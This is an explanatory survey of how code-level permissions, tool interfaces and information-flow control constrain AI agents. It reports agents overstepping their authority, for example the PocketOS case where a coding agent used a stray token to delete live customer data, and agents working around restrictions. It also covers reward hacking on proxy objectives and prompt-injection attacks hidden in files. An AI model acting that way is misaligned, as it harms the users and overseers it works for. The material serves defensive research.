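In a 1995 study, researchers had pilots fly toward the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting, to determine when a takeover would be a nuisance. Based on the results, the developers counted a takeover as nuisance-free if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still work. This limit leaves little room for errors in the map or the predicted path, so it somewhat reduces protection in exchange for the pilots' trust.

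Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and having that option made them trust it more. They can also choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying, which reduces their protection without removing it. When a learned policy is in control instead of a pilot, it must not be able to turn the backup off or change the backup's mode.

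## Tool interfaces that fix part of an AI agent's action

A robot's action is a list of numbers, and fixed logic can change those numbers before they reach the motors. A language-model agent acts by calling other software, for example to refund an order or delete a file. The fixed logic can therefore go into the tool interface, which determines what functions the agent can call and what arguments it can pass. If the refund tool lets the agent fill in only an order number and a reason, ordinary code determines everything else about the refund.

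### From proposal to result

A language model on its own only produces text. Another program, the host, runs the model and turns some of its text into actions. Suppose a shop's agent handles complaints and can issue refunds. One call goes through these steps:

1. The host gives the model a description of each tool. The refund tool takes two arguments, an order number and a reason.
2. The model reads a complaint and outputs a structured proposal, with the tool's name, order 1047 and the reason "arrived damaged". No money has moved yet.
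3. The host validates the proposal. It checks that the tool exists, that the arguments have the right form and that the shop's rules allow this call.
4. The host adds the credential that the payment service requires, such as a secret token, and sends the request. The model never receives the credential.
5. The payment service runs its own checks, pays the refund and returns a result.
6. The host passes some or all of the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step.

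Surapani and colleagues argue that software should check whether an action is allowed at each call, rather than only once at the start, when it gives the agent a broad credential. For example, a valid credential on a refund request shows which program sent it but not that anyone wanted that refund, because the customer who complained, the model that chose the refund and the program that holds the credential are all separate.

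The checks in step 3 work only if the agent can't bypass them. If the agent can also run commands on a computer that stores the payment credential in a file, it can read the file and contact the payment service directly.

### What code can fix

Code can restrict the agent at several levels. The table gives one rule for each, again for the shop's agent.

| What code fixes | Example of a rule | What the rule prevents |
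|---|---|---|
| Which tools exist | The agent can look up an order, refund it or pass the case to a person | Deleting a customer's account |
| When a tool works | Refunds work only from 9:00 to 17:00, while staff are on duty | A run of refunds overnight |
| Which objects a tool can reach | Only orders from the past 30 days without a refund are eligible | A second refund for the same order |
| Which values an argument can take | The reason must be one of four codes | Sending a customer's address out in the reason field |
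| What data comes back | The agent receives the order's contents and status but no card number | Leaking the card number |
| What subagents inherit | A subagent that sorts complaints can only look up orders | A refund by the subagent |

Listing the calls that an agent may make is safer than listing the calls it may not. A rule that blocks the database command DROP, which removes a table, still lets the agent empty the table with DELETE. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1970s survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, adds that engineers who forget to permit something useful soon hear complaints because the system refuses it, but if they forget to forbid something harmful, nobody may notice until it happens.

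The rules also need to apply to actions with a clear meaning. Some agents operate a web browser by clicking and typing, and the same click can refund an order or close a window, depending on what is on the screen. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, consider it pointless to write security rules for individual clicks and keystrokes. They describe a system, ceLLMate, that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website. Software can recognise a refund request in those messages, whichever buttons the agent pressed.

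Agents can also start subagents to do part of a task. Surapani and colleagues describe a well-designed system as one in which authority can only shrink as one agent passes it to another. Restricting each subagent separately isn't enough if their effects add up. If an agent with a refund limit of $500 a day starts ten subagents and each gets its own $500 limit, together they can refund $5,000 a day. They need to share a single $500 limit. Surapani and colleagues name such limits on combined effects as one of the two main gaps in current designs.

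### Least privilege and capabilities

These methods come from early research on computers that several people used at once. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965) described a system in which every running program has a list of capabilities. Each capability names an object, such as a section of memory, and states what the program may do with it. A program can't use an object that isn't on its list.

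Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use an object. The tokens that agents use today work similarly, since a service generally accepts a token from any program that presents it. Leaving a powerful token in a file is therefore dangerous, because any program that can read the file can do whatever the token allows.

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges they need for their job. This limits the damage from accidents and attacks, and leaves fewer programs to examine after a privilege is misused. Their principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access. If the shop suspends refunds at noon, a host that checked the agent's permissions in the morning has to check them again.

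The "protected subsystem" described in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" closely resembles a tool interface. It is a set of programs with sole access to some data, and other programs can use that data only by calling the subsystem at fixed entry points. The paper's examples of rules it could enforce include allowing access only on weekdays from 9:00 to 16:00, returning only the average of the values in a file, and allowing changes only when two users agree. The first rule restricts when a tool works, the second restricts what data it returns, and the third is an approval step.

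### A refund agent's worst day

Suppose 200 of the shop's orders are eligible for a refund, and each cost $40. The agent chooses an order and a reason. Code then does the rest:

- It rejects the call if the order is not eligible.
- It looks up the amount that the customer paid.
- It rejects the call if this amount would take the day's total above $500.
- It pays the original card and marks the order as refunded.

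To apply the any-policy test, we can imagine an agent that tries to refund everything. Without the daily cap, it could refund all 200 orders at once, for a loss of $8,000. With the cap, it can make 12 refunds a day, or $480, because a thirteenth would bring the total to $520. Refunding all 200 orders would take 17 days, which gives the shop time to notice. The cap doesn't limit the loss over a year, just as a bound on each residual correction doesn't limit the sum of the corrections.

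If the agent can write to the shop's database, where the refund code reads amounts and card details, it could change each amount from $40 to $4,000, replace the customers' cards with a single card and reset the day's total to zero after every refund. It could then refund $800,000 across the 200 orders, unless the payment service has its own limits. It could also delete the order records. The refund code is unchanged, but the agent now controls the data that the code relies on.

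| | Refund tool only | Write access to the database |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per order | $40 | Whatever the agent enters |
| Recipient | The card that paid | Any card |
| Loss in one day | $480 | No limit within the shop's software |
| Damage to records | Wrong refunds and reasons | Any record changed or deleted |

The tool enforces its limits reliably only if its code handles simultaneous calls and lost replies. If the day's total is $440 and two calls arrive together, both may read $440, pass the check and bring the total to $520. To prevent this, the code has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step that no other call can interrupt. If the payment service pays a refund but its reply never arrives, a second attempt could pay the customer twice. A fixed reference number for each order lets the payment service recognise the repeat.

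The cap can also delay or block refunds that customers deserve. If 20 customers deserve refunds on the same day, eight have to wait or get help from a person. A bad agent could also use up the $500 on the wrong orders within a minute of opening, which would block every genuine refund that day. Saltzer and Schroeder count preventing authorised people from using a system as one of three basic security violations.

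### Why a written rule is weaker than a permission

The shop could instead put "never refund more than $500 a day" in the agent's instructions. The agent would probably obey, but nothing would stop it if it didn't. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs and the context. They compare this to an access check that works 99 percent of the time, which leaves 1 percent for an attacker to exploit. The risk adds up over many attempts, as it does with a shield that allows a small risk at each step, and attackers can also search for inputs that make the model break the rule.

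Permissions can enforce only rules that code can evaluate. Code can compare a total with $500, but it can't easily tell whether a customer's complaint is honest, so a shop has to leave that judgment to the model or to a person. The right permissions may also change from one task to the next, which makes them harder to write in advance.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measured how well agents stay within their authority when only instructions restrain them. Its benchmark has 286 tasks, built from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised. Each task has a list of actions that the user had not authorised. The test environment left those actions technically possible and always offered a way to finish the task without them.

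They ran every task with four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2 percent of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across configurations. The table shows how the rate varied with the circumstances.

| Comparison | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
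| Malicious injection / benign pressure | 17.6% / 23.5% |
| Action causes direct harm / causes no direct harm | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% |

The second row compares 87 matched pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, planted text pushed the agent to overstep. In the other, the pressure came from ordinary sources such as files, messages or events during the task. Agents overstepped significantly more often under ordinary pressure, so a defence that only detects attacks would miss many of these failures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within their authority.

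The differences in the first and third rows were not statistically significant. The fourth difference was significant, but it doesn't prove that asking the user caused the improvement, because agents may ask more often in tasks where they would have behaved well anyway.

Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. They built the tasks from situations in which agents had already overstepped, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. However, they counted only the unauthorised actions on each task's list, so they may have missed others.

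The study had no comparison group with enforced permissions, but permissions would clearly have blocked some of the failures. In one run, a user asked for a target figure from the agent's workspace, and the agent searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file. A file tool that could open only the workspace would have prevented this, whatever the model's reasons for looking elsewhere. In the paper's opening example, a user asks which emails to archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. Read-only mailbox access would have been enough for that request.

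### What users report

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues looked for similar failures in ordinary use. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for cases where an agent had not carried out a task as the user expected. The model found 6,623 such cases in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted the cases into 23 categories.

In 15.7 percent of the cases, the agent failed to respect the limits of its role. Excluding agents that asked for permission too often, the share is 14.4 percent, and about half of those cases involved work outside the requested task. In another 13 percent of all cases, the agent ignored an explicit instruction. The cases are complaints people chose to post, mostly about coding, so these shares don't show how often agents fail.

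The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five of 23 kinds of failure. Of the 17 asked about agents bypassing security controls, five had experienced it. Respondents rated this and information leaks as the two most severe failures. Across all categories, they expected more severe failures to be harder to notice. This is a reason to block such failures in advance, because users can't reverse a mistake that nobody has noticed.

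However, the most common long-term remedy people proposed was to change the agent's instructions (36 percent of the remedies). Users did favour changing permissions when an agent had exceeded its role. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest permissions than people who had experienced one, who tended to rewrite the instructions or check the agent's work themselves. Mittal and colleagues regard these as the more practical responses. They are easy to apply, but a rewritten instruction can fail in the same way as the original.

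Permissions also have to cover indirect ways of taking an action. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

### The PocketOS deletion

An incident in April 2026 shows how an agent can get past a tool interface. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a post on X (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). On 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

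The agent looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent a single request to Railway, which hosted the database, and deleted the volume that held the live customer data. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*). After Crane wrote the post, Railway recovered the data by Monday, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*).

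The agent's instructions included rules against destructive actions. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted one of these rules and admitted to breaking every principle it had been given. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This may be true, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action. The rule it quoted was about destructive commands in git, a version-control tool, whereas the agent made the deletion through a request to Railway. A written rule can fail because the model ignores it or because its author didn't think of the action.

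The token included the right to delete live storage volumes, though neither the staging task nor managing domains required it. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had access to the whole account, the broadest level available. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's website didn't make it obvious which one to choose.

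Railway's *Public API* documentation describes a project token that works in only one environment of one project. If the only token the agent could access had been a project token for staging, Railway would presumably have rejected the request to delete a live volume. But PocketOS may have needed the token to manage domains in the live environment. A project token for that environment might still have allowed the deletion, because the documentation lists no way to restrict project tokens to particular operations. A token that could only add and remove domains would have prevented the deletion even in the live environment. Crane called for tokens that can be limited by operation as well as by environment.

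PocketOS could also have kept the token out of any file the agent could read, or blocked the agent's commands from contacting Railway. Crane also wants services to require confirmation of destructive operations through a step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as entering a code sent by text message.

Railway's own fix was to make the deletion reversible. It already kept volumes for 48 hours after a customer deleted them on its website, but it erased them at once if the request came through its programming interface. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained the difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). The delay would not have prevented the outage, but PocketOS could have restored its data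 as soon as it noticed the deletion.

Crane wrote that the agent's request also deleted the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says that the request only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere for disaster recovery. Railway now delays deleting backups too.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's dedicated tool server, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and claims that an agent therefore can't "go rogue". That claim applies, at most, to what the agent does through that server. An agent that can also run commands on a computer where someone has left an old account token in a file can still do what the PocketOS agent did.

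## Setting an agent's permissions for each task

The PocketOS agent didn't need permission to delete live data for its task in the staging environment, but an agent that closes customers' accounts might. A fixed set of permissions has to cover every task an agent may receive, so it is too broad for most of them and can still be too narrow for a task that nobody foresaw. Several recent systems therefore set an agent's permissions for each task or each step. Often, another language model works out which permissions are needed.

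### The same action in different tasks

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines skills, packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. One skill records a user's work sessions and turns them into a report. If the user asks for a graph of the past week, the agent only has to read local records. But the skill also contains instructions to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect details of the computer and its command history. Sending the report would be fine if the user had asked for that.

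One study counts an action as over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. The study's software generates requests, runs each skill with and without the action, and has a language model judge the results. The software found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 published skills, or about 10 percent.

We can compare the main ways of narrowing permissions using a single request. Suppose an office assistant can read files, send email and transfer money, and a user gives it a PDF of a plumber's bill for $480 and writes "pay this invoice". An attacker might have hidden an instruction in the PDF to transfer another $5,000 to a different account, or might have replaced the plumber's account number. The changed account number is harder to catch, because the assistant can do exactly what the user asked and still pay the attacker.

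### Showing only the tools for the next step

Researchers often test defences against planted instructions on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It pairs these tasks with attacks hidden in emails, files and web pages. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and the completion rate is the share of user tasks the agent finishes.

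At the start of a task, a simple defence has the model choose the tools it needs and hides the rest. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *DRIFT* that this reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 30.7 to 7.6 percent with GPT-4o-mini. The defended agent also used about 40 percent fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than an undefended one, because the model had fewer tool descriptions to read. But paying an invoice requires the transfer tool, which would then stay available while the assistant reads the PDF.

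Risk-aware causal gating, which Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose, updates the visible tools at every step. Each tool has a written contract that lists the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorisation it needs. For the invoice, the steps would be:

1. The assistant can call only the tool that reads the file.
2. A transfer would now complete the task, but its contract requires the fact "payment confirmed". The software shows the confirmation tool instead.
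3. The user confirms the payment, the software records this, and the transfer tool appears.

If no trusted tool can supply the missing fact, the software stops and asks for help. If several routes reach the goal, it picks the one with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus λ times their total risk. Low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4. With λ = 2, a single high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the software would choose a route of up to eight low-risk steps instead.

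Iyer and Babu came close to running the any-policy test. Their simulated agent obeyed every planted instruction for which it had the tool. Every attack succeeded when the agent could use all 100 tools, and 25 percent succeeded when it could use only the next useful tools, whatever their risk. With gating, no attacks succeeded. For seven real models, including Claude Opus 4, gating also reduced the success rate from 25 percent to zero. With gating, the models still completed every task that needed a risky tool, but they used about 17 percent more tokens. However, Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, contracts and attacks themselves, and they have not tested the method on AgentDojo.

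The gate's protection depends on the contracts. When the researchers let planted text forge an authorisation, the success rate returned to 25 percent. Some of their contracts also look too permissive, since reading an email is enough to approve deleting it. The gate doesn't check arguments either, so once the user has confirmed the $480 payment, the assistant could transfer $5,000 to the attacker unless the transfer tool accepts only the confirmed details.

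### Deriving the permitted calls from the request

Software can set some arguments of an agent's tool calls before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, gives the example of "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The agent plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe. Text planted in the calendar could corrupt the message but not change its recipient.

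DRIFT, the system that Li and colleagues developed, starts with a plan of this kind but lets it change. It has three parts, and each relies on a language model:

- The planner receives only the user's request. It lists the expected calls in order, with a checklist for the arguments of each.
- The validator handles calls that depart from the plan. It allows those that only read data. If a call changes data or contacts someone, a model judges whether it fits the user's intent. If it doesn't, DRIFT asks the user, which the tests counted as a refusal.
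- The isolator removes instructions that conflict with the request from tool results before the agent receives them.

For the invoice, the planner would list reading the file and making one transfer. It can require the amount and account number to come from the file, but it can't specify their values because nobody has opened the file yet. An extra transfer of $5,000 departs from the plan and goes to the validator, but a changed account number fits the plan.

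The table shows what each part contributed on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Completion, no attack | Completion under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Planner | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| All three parts | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan alone stopped most attacks but lowered task completion by about 20 percentage points. It did worst on tasks with three or more steps, where the agent often has to react to what it finds. Adding the validator recovered most of the lost completion but let more attacks through. With GPT-4o, the full system reduced the attack success rate from 51.7 to 1.7 percent.

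DRIFT used 2.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and CaMeL used 7.4 times as many. CaMeL is a Google DeepMind system that turns the request into a small program and tracks the data passing through it. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 35.4 percent of tasks under attack. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Li and colleagues found that every defence did poorly and that CaMeL completed no tasks.

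Software can also rewrite an argument instead of blocking the call. In an example from *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026), a user asks about the weather near their cancer hospital. The agent's call to the weather service includes the hospital's name and address, which ToolMinimize replaces with "New York, NY". In tests with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, 81 to 88 percent of calls contained unnecessary private data. Instructions to protect privacy reduced this to between 36 and 76 percent. ToolMinimize typically adds less than 2 milliseconds per call, but it recognised, and so could remove, only 43 to 70 percent of the private items, depending on the category.

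### Tracking where data came from

A plan can't distinguish the plumber's account number from an attacker's, because both would come from the same file. Information-flow control instead attaches labels to data and checks them before each call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses one label for whether data is trusted and another for who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. A result based on a trusted and an untrusted source is untrusted.

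Code then enforces two rules. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a transfer, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. In a basic version, everything the model has read counts as an influence, so the assistant can no longer transfer money once it opens the PDF.

FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues, avoids some of this by storing untrusted data in variables. The main model receives a variable's name but not its contents. It can pass the variable to a tool, or ask a separate model that has no tools to extract something from it. The assistant could therefore decide on a transfer using only the user's request, and fill in the amount and account number from variables it never reads. A hidden instruction to send another $5,000 would not reach the model that chooses the tool calls.

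A policy that checks only the decision to make a transfer, as the policies in the AgentDojo tests did, would still allow a transfer to the changed account number. A stricter policy can also require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message. It would block transfers to both the attacker's account number and the plumber's, since both numbers are untrusted.

One solution is to restrict what the untrusted file can determine. FIDES can limit the separate model's answer to yes or no, or to an item from a list. If the user has 20 saved payees, the file could determine only which of the 20 gets the money. An attacker could then cause a payment to the wrong saved payee but not to a new account. The amount would need its own limit. The AgentDojo tests did not include these restricted answers.

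The table shows the results with GPT-4o. Completion rates are for tasks without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

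The zeros exclude cases that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successful attacks but that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or permitted, such as Slack messages that the policy allowed. They also depend on correct labels. The researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but nobody has a list of the fields that attacks will use in a real deployment.

GPT-4o sometimes confused the variables, which caused much of the drop in completed banking tasks. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, up from 41 percent. But a better model can't recover tasks that the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent.

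### Who writes the policy

Developers can review and test their rules before anyone uses the agent, but they don't know what a user will ask for. They may also be unable to identify the smallest set of permissions that is sufficient for a task, because there can be more than one. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, using tasks generated from them. In Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's business services, 30 to 33 percent of the tasks had several minimal permission sets, none contained in another. The share was 3 percent for Google.

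Two Google permissions each allow an agent to read the details of a project in BigQuery, a database service. One covers 286 operations in 10 services, including some that change data. The other covers 565 operations in 27 services, all of them read-only. The better choice depends on whether the user is more worried about damage or about leaks. Xu proposes showing such alternatives to whoever approves the permission.

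Users know what they want, but they may not understand the options, and they may stop reading permission requests if they get too many. A model can write the permissions for each task without asking the user, but it may misread the task. If DRIFT's planner took "pay this invoice" to mean every invoice in the folder, it would permit all of those payments. When fixed code enforces a plan that a model wrote, the boundary itself is learned, so the any-policy guarantee covers only the boundary the model wrote, which may differ from what the user meant.

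DRIFT's boundary can also move during the task, because a model decides whether to add calls to the plan. SkillScope relies on a learned model even for part of the enforcement. It writes conditions into a skill's instructions, such as sending a report only if the user asks for it, and the agent's own model decides whether each condition holds. In tests, this removed 89 percent of the over-privileged actions without breaking any legitimate task, but a model that ignored a condition could still take the restricted action.

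Models that approve individual actions make mistakes too. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), Anthropic's two-stage classifier for such decisions missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped.

Software can check some written policies by experiment. In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model translate a coding agent's rule files into a list of permissions. Their software then removes one permission at a time and runs the task again. If the result still passes its tests, that task didn't need the permission, though another task might.

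### Completed tasks and requests for approval

Deterministic policies, which are rules that code enforces the same way every time, have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. They consider the comparison unfair because the protected agent has to finish without help, while the ordinary agent takes consequential actions that would need a person's approval in many real products.

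They propose two further measures. One is the total number of approvals that an agent needs in the tasks it completes. The other is the completion rate with at most k approvals per task:

TCR@k = tasks completed with k approvals or fewer / all tasks

TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks that the agent finishes without asking anyone. The table gives both measures on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini. Prudentia is a version of FIDES whose model also receives the labels and rules, so it can take them into account when planning.

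| Agent | Finished without approval | Approvals in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48 |
| Asks only when a basic label check fails | 35.5% | 32 |
| FIDES, asks when a check fails | 50.1% | 19 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

On these measures, strict rules give the agent more independence, because the software can identify which actions don't need a person's approval. With unlimited approvals, the ordinary agent and the two simpler protected agents had similar overall completion rates.

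Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. For the invoice, endorsement saves the user no steps and is riskier, because it also covers any hidden text in the PDF. If the user approves the transfer instead, they can check the amount and recipient.

Kolluri and colleagues assumed, when counting approvals, that people would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones, so the results don't show how well tired or hurried users would decide. The label checks also don't catch ordinary mistakes, so an assistant that misread the user's own instructions could make the wrong payment without asking for approval.

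### Choosing tools and knowing when to ask

Permissions would matter less if agents reliably chose the least powerful tool that would do the job. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using 544 simulated scenarios. Each had three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, and any of the six could complete the task. The lower-privilege tools sometimes failed temporarily, for example with a connection error.

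Six of the 11 models used a higher-privilege tool too early in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The rate was 65 percent for the small model Qwen3-8B, but below 10 percent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a higher-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to a higher-privilege tool in 13 scenarios after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two.

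Xu found a different weakness in six frontier models. When choosing from lists of sufficient permissions, the models picked a minimal one 99 percent of the time. But in 22 percent of decisions, another option was no riskier on any of the four measures, such as the number of operations it allowed.

An agent can also limit its own authority by asking before it acts. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether models ask when they should. It gave ten models 156 scenarios and had them choose whether to act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent can reasonably move the files to the trash, but it may need to ask before deleting them permanently.

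The models' choices matched the majority choice of three human annotators in 51 to 73 percent of scenarios. The annotators often disagreed with one another, so their majority is a rough standard. Most models became more cautious when an action was irreversible, but whether other people would see the result made almost no difference.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked less often during the tasks than it had chosen to when judging proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask permission in 47.5 percent of its judgments, but it asked the user a question in only 4.2 percent of the tasks. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Still, a model's answers about when it should ask are poor evidence that it will ask while carrying out a task.

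Three of the models did much better with explicit written rules, making the right decision 97 to 100 percent of the time. For the invoice, the rule could be to ask the user before paying any new recipient. The host can enforce this rule with code that compares the account number with the list of saved payees, and ask the user even if the model doesn't.

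## Harm that passes through permitted actions

Permissions limit which actions an agent can take, but they don't ensure that it chooses well among those actions. A refund agent that can only refund eligible orders can still turn down every customer who deserves a refund. If its objective leaves out part of what the shop wants, it may do more harm as it gets better at pursuing that objective.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

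Economists studied the same problem in human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about teachers' pay. If pay depends on pupils' test scores, teachers may concentrate on the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the paper's model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some of them.

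In one version, a contractor renovates a house. The owner wants the work done carefully and on time but can measure only the finishing date, and a job done without any care is worth nothing. For a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are split between care and speed, so the owner can ask for the best mix. If the owner adds even a small bonus for speed, every hour spent on care costs the contractor money. The contractor then spends no time on care, which makes the job worthless, so the best contract has no bonus.

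This result assumes that the contractor gains nothing from careful work and can move hours freely between the tasks. If doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can improve both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an employer can ban a private activity during working hours but can't ration it. Suppose an hour of work is worth $20 to the employer, and t hours of private business are worth 36t − 4t² dollars to the employee. On a fixed wage, the employee spends 4.5 hours on private business, after which more time adds nothing. Those hours are worth $81 to the employee but would have produced $90 if spent on work, so a ban is better. With a commission of $12 for each hour's output, the employee stops after 3 hours. The private business is then worth $72, compared with $60 from work, so the employer should allow it.

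When performance is harder to measure, an employer should pay a smaller commission and ban more activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom write that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives". They also find that one worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure and another worker the rest. This suggests giving a learned policy the dimensions whose results engineers can measure well and leaving the others to a person. A policy doesn't dislike effort or risk as a worker might, but the contractor example depends only on limited attention and a reward for part of the job.

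Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory to AI agents. They prove that, under their assumptions, an agent puts too little effort into every quality that its evaluation omits. Adding tools makes this worse, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own test. Going from five tools to 20 raises the number of pairs from 10 to 190. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities evaluated falls toward zero. This result may be too pessimistic, because one rule can cover many pairs. For example, a daily spending cap covers every combination of tools that spends money.

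### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how bad the result can get. Their model makes these assumptions:

- A person values several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls.
- The robot's objective, or proxy, includes only some of the attributes.
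- The robot keeps improving the proxy until it reaches the highest possible value or, if there is no highest value, without end.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The highest possible total is 20, when each attribute is 5. A system that maximises only two of them ends with about 7.1 for each of those and zero for the others, for a total of about 14.1.

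The loss can be much larger if neglecting an attribute is disastrous. Suppose an agent divides 12 staff hours a day among taking orders, packing them and answering complaints. If these tasks get a, b and c hours, the true value of the day is ln a + ln b + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. The agent's objective is only ln a + ln b.

| Hours for orders, packing and complaints | Agent's objective | True value |
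|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 4 (start) | 2.48 | 3.87 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |
| 5.995, 5.995, 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

The agent first improves the day by moving hours from orders to packing, but then it takes hours from complaints. The objective cannot exceed ln 36, or about 3.58, but the true value falls without limit as the time for complaints approaches zero.

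Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens with any proxy that omits an attribute, under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must become impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. "Without limit" describes their model better than it describes a real shop, which can lose only so much by ignoring complaints.

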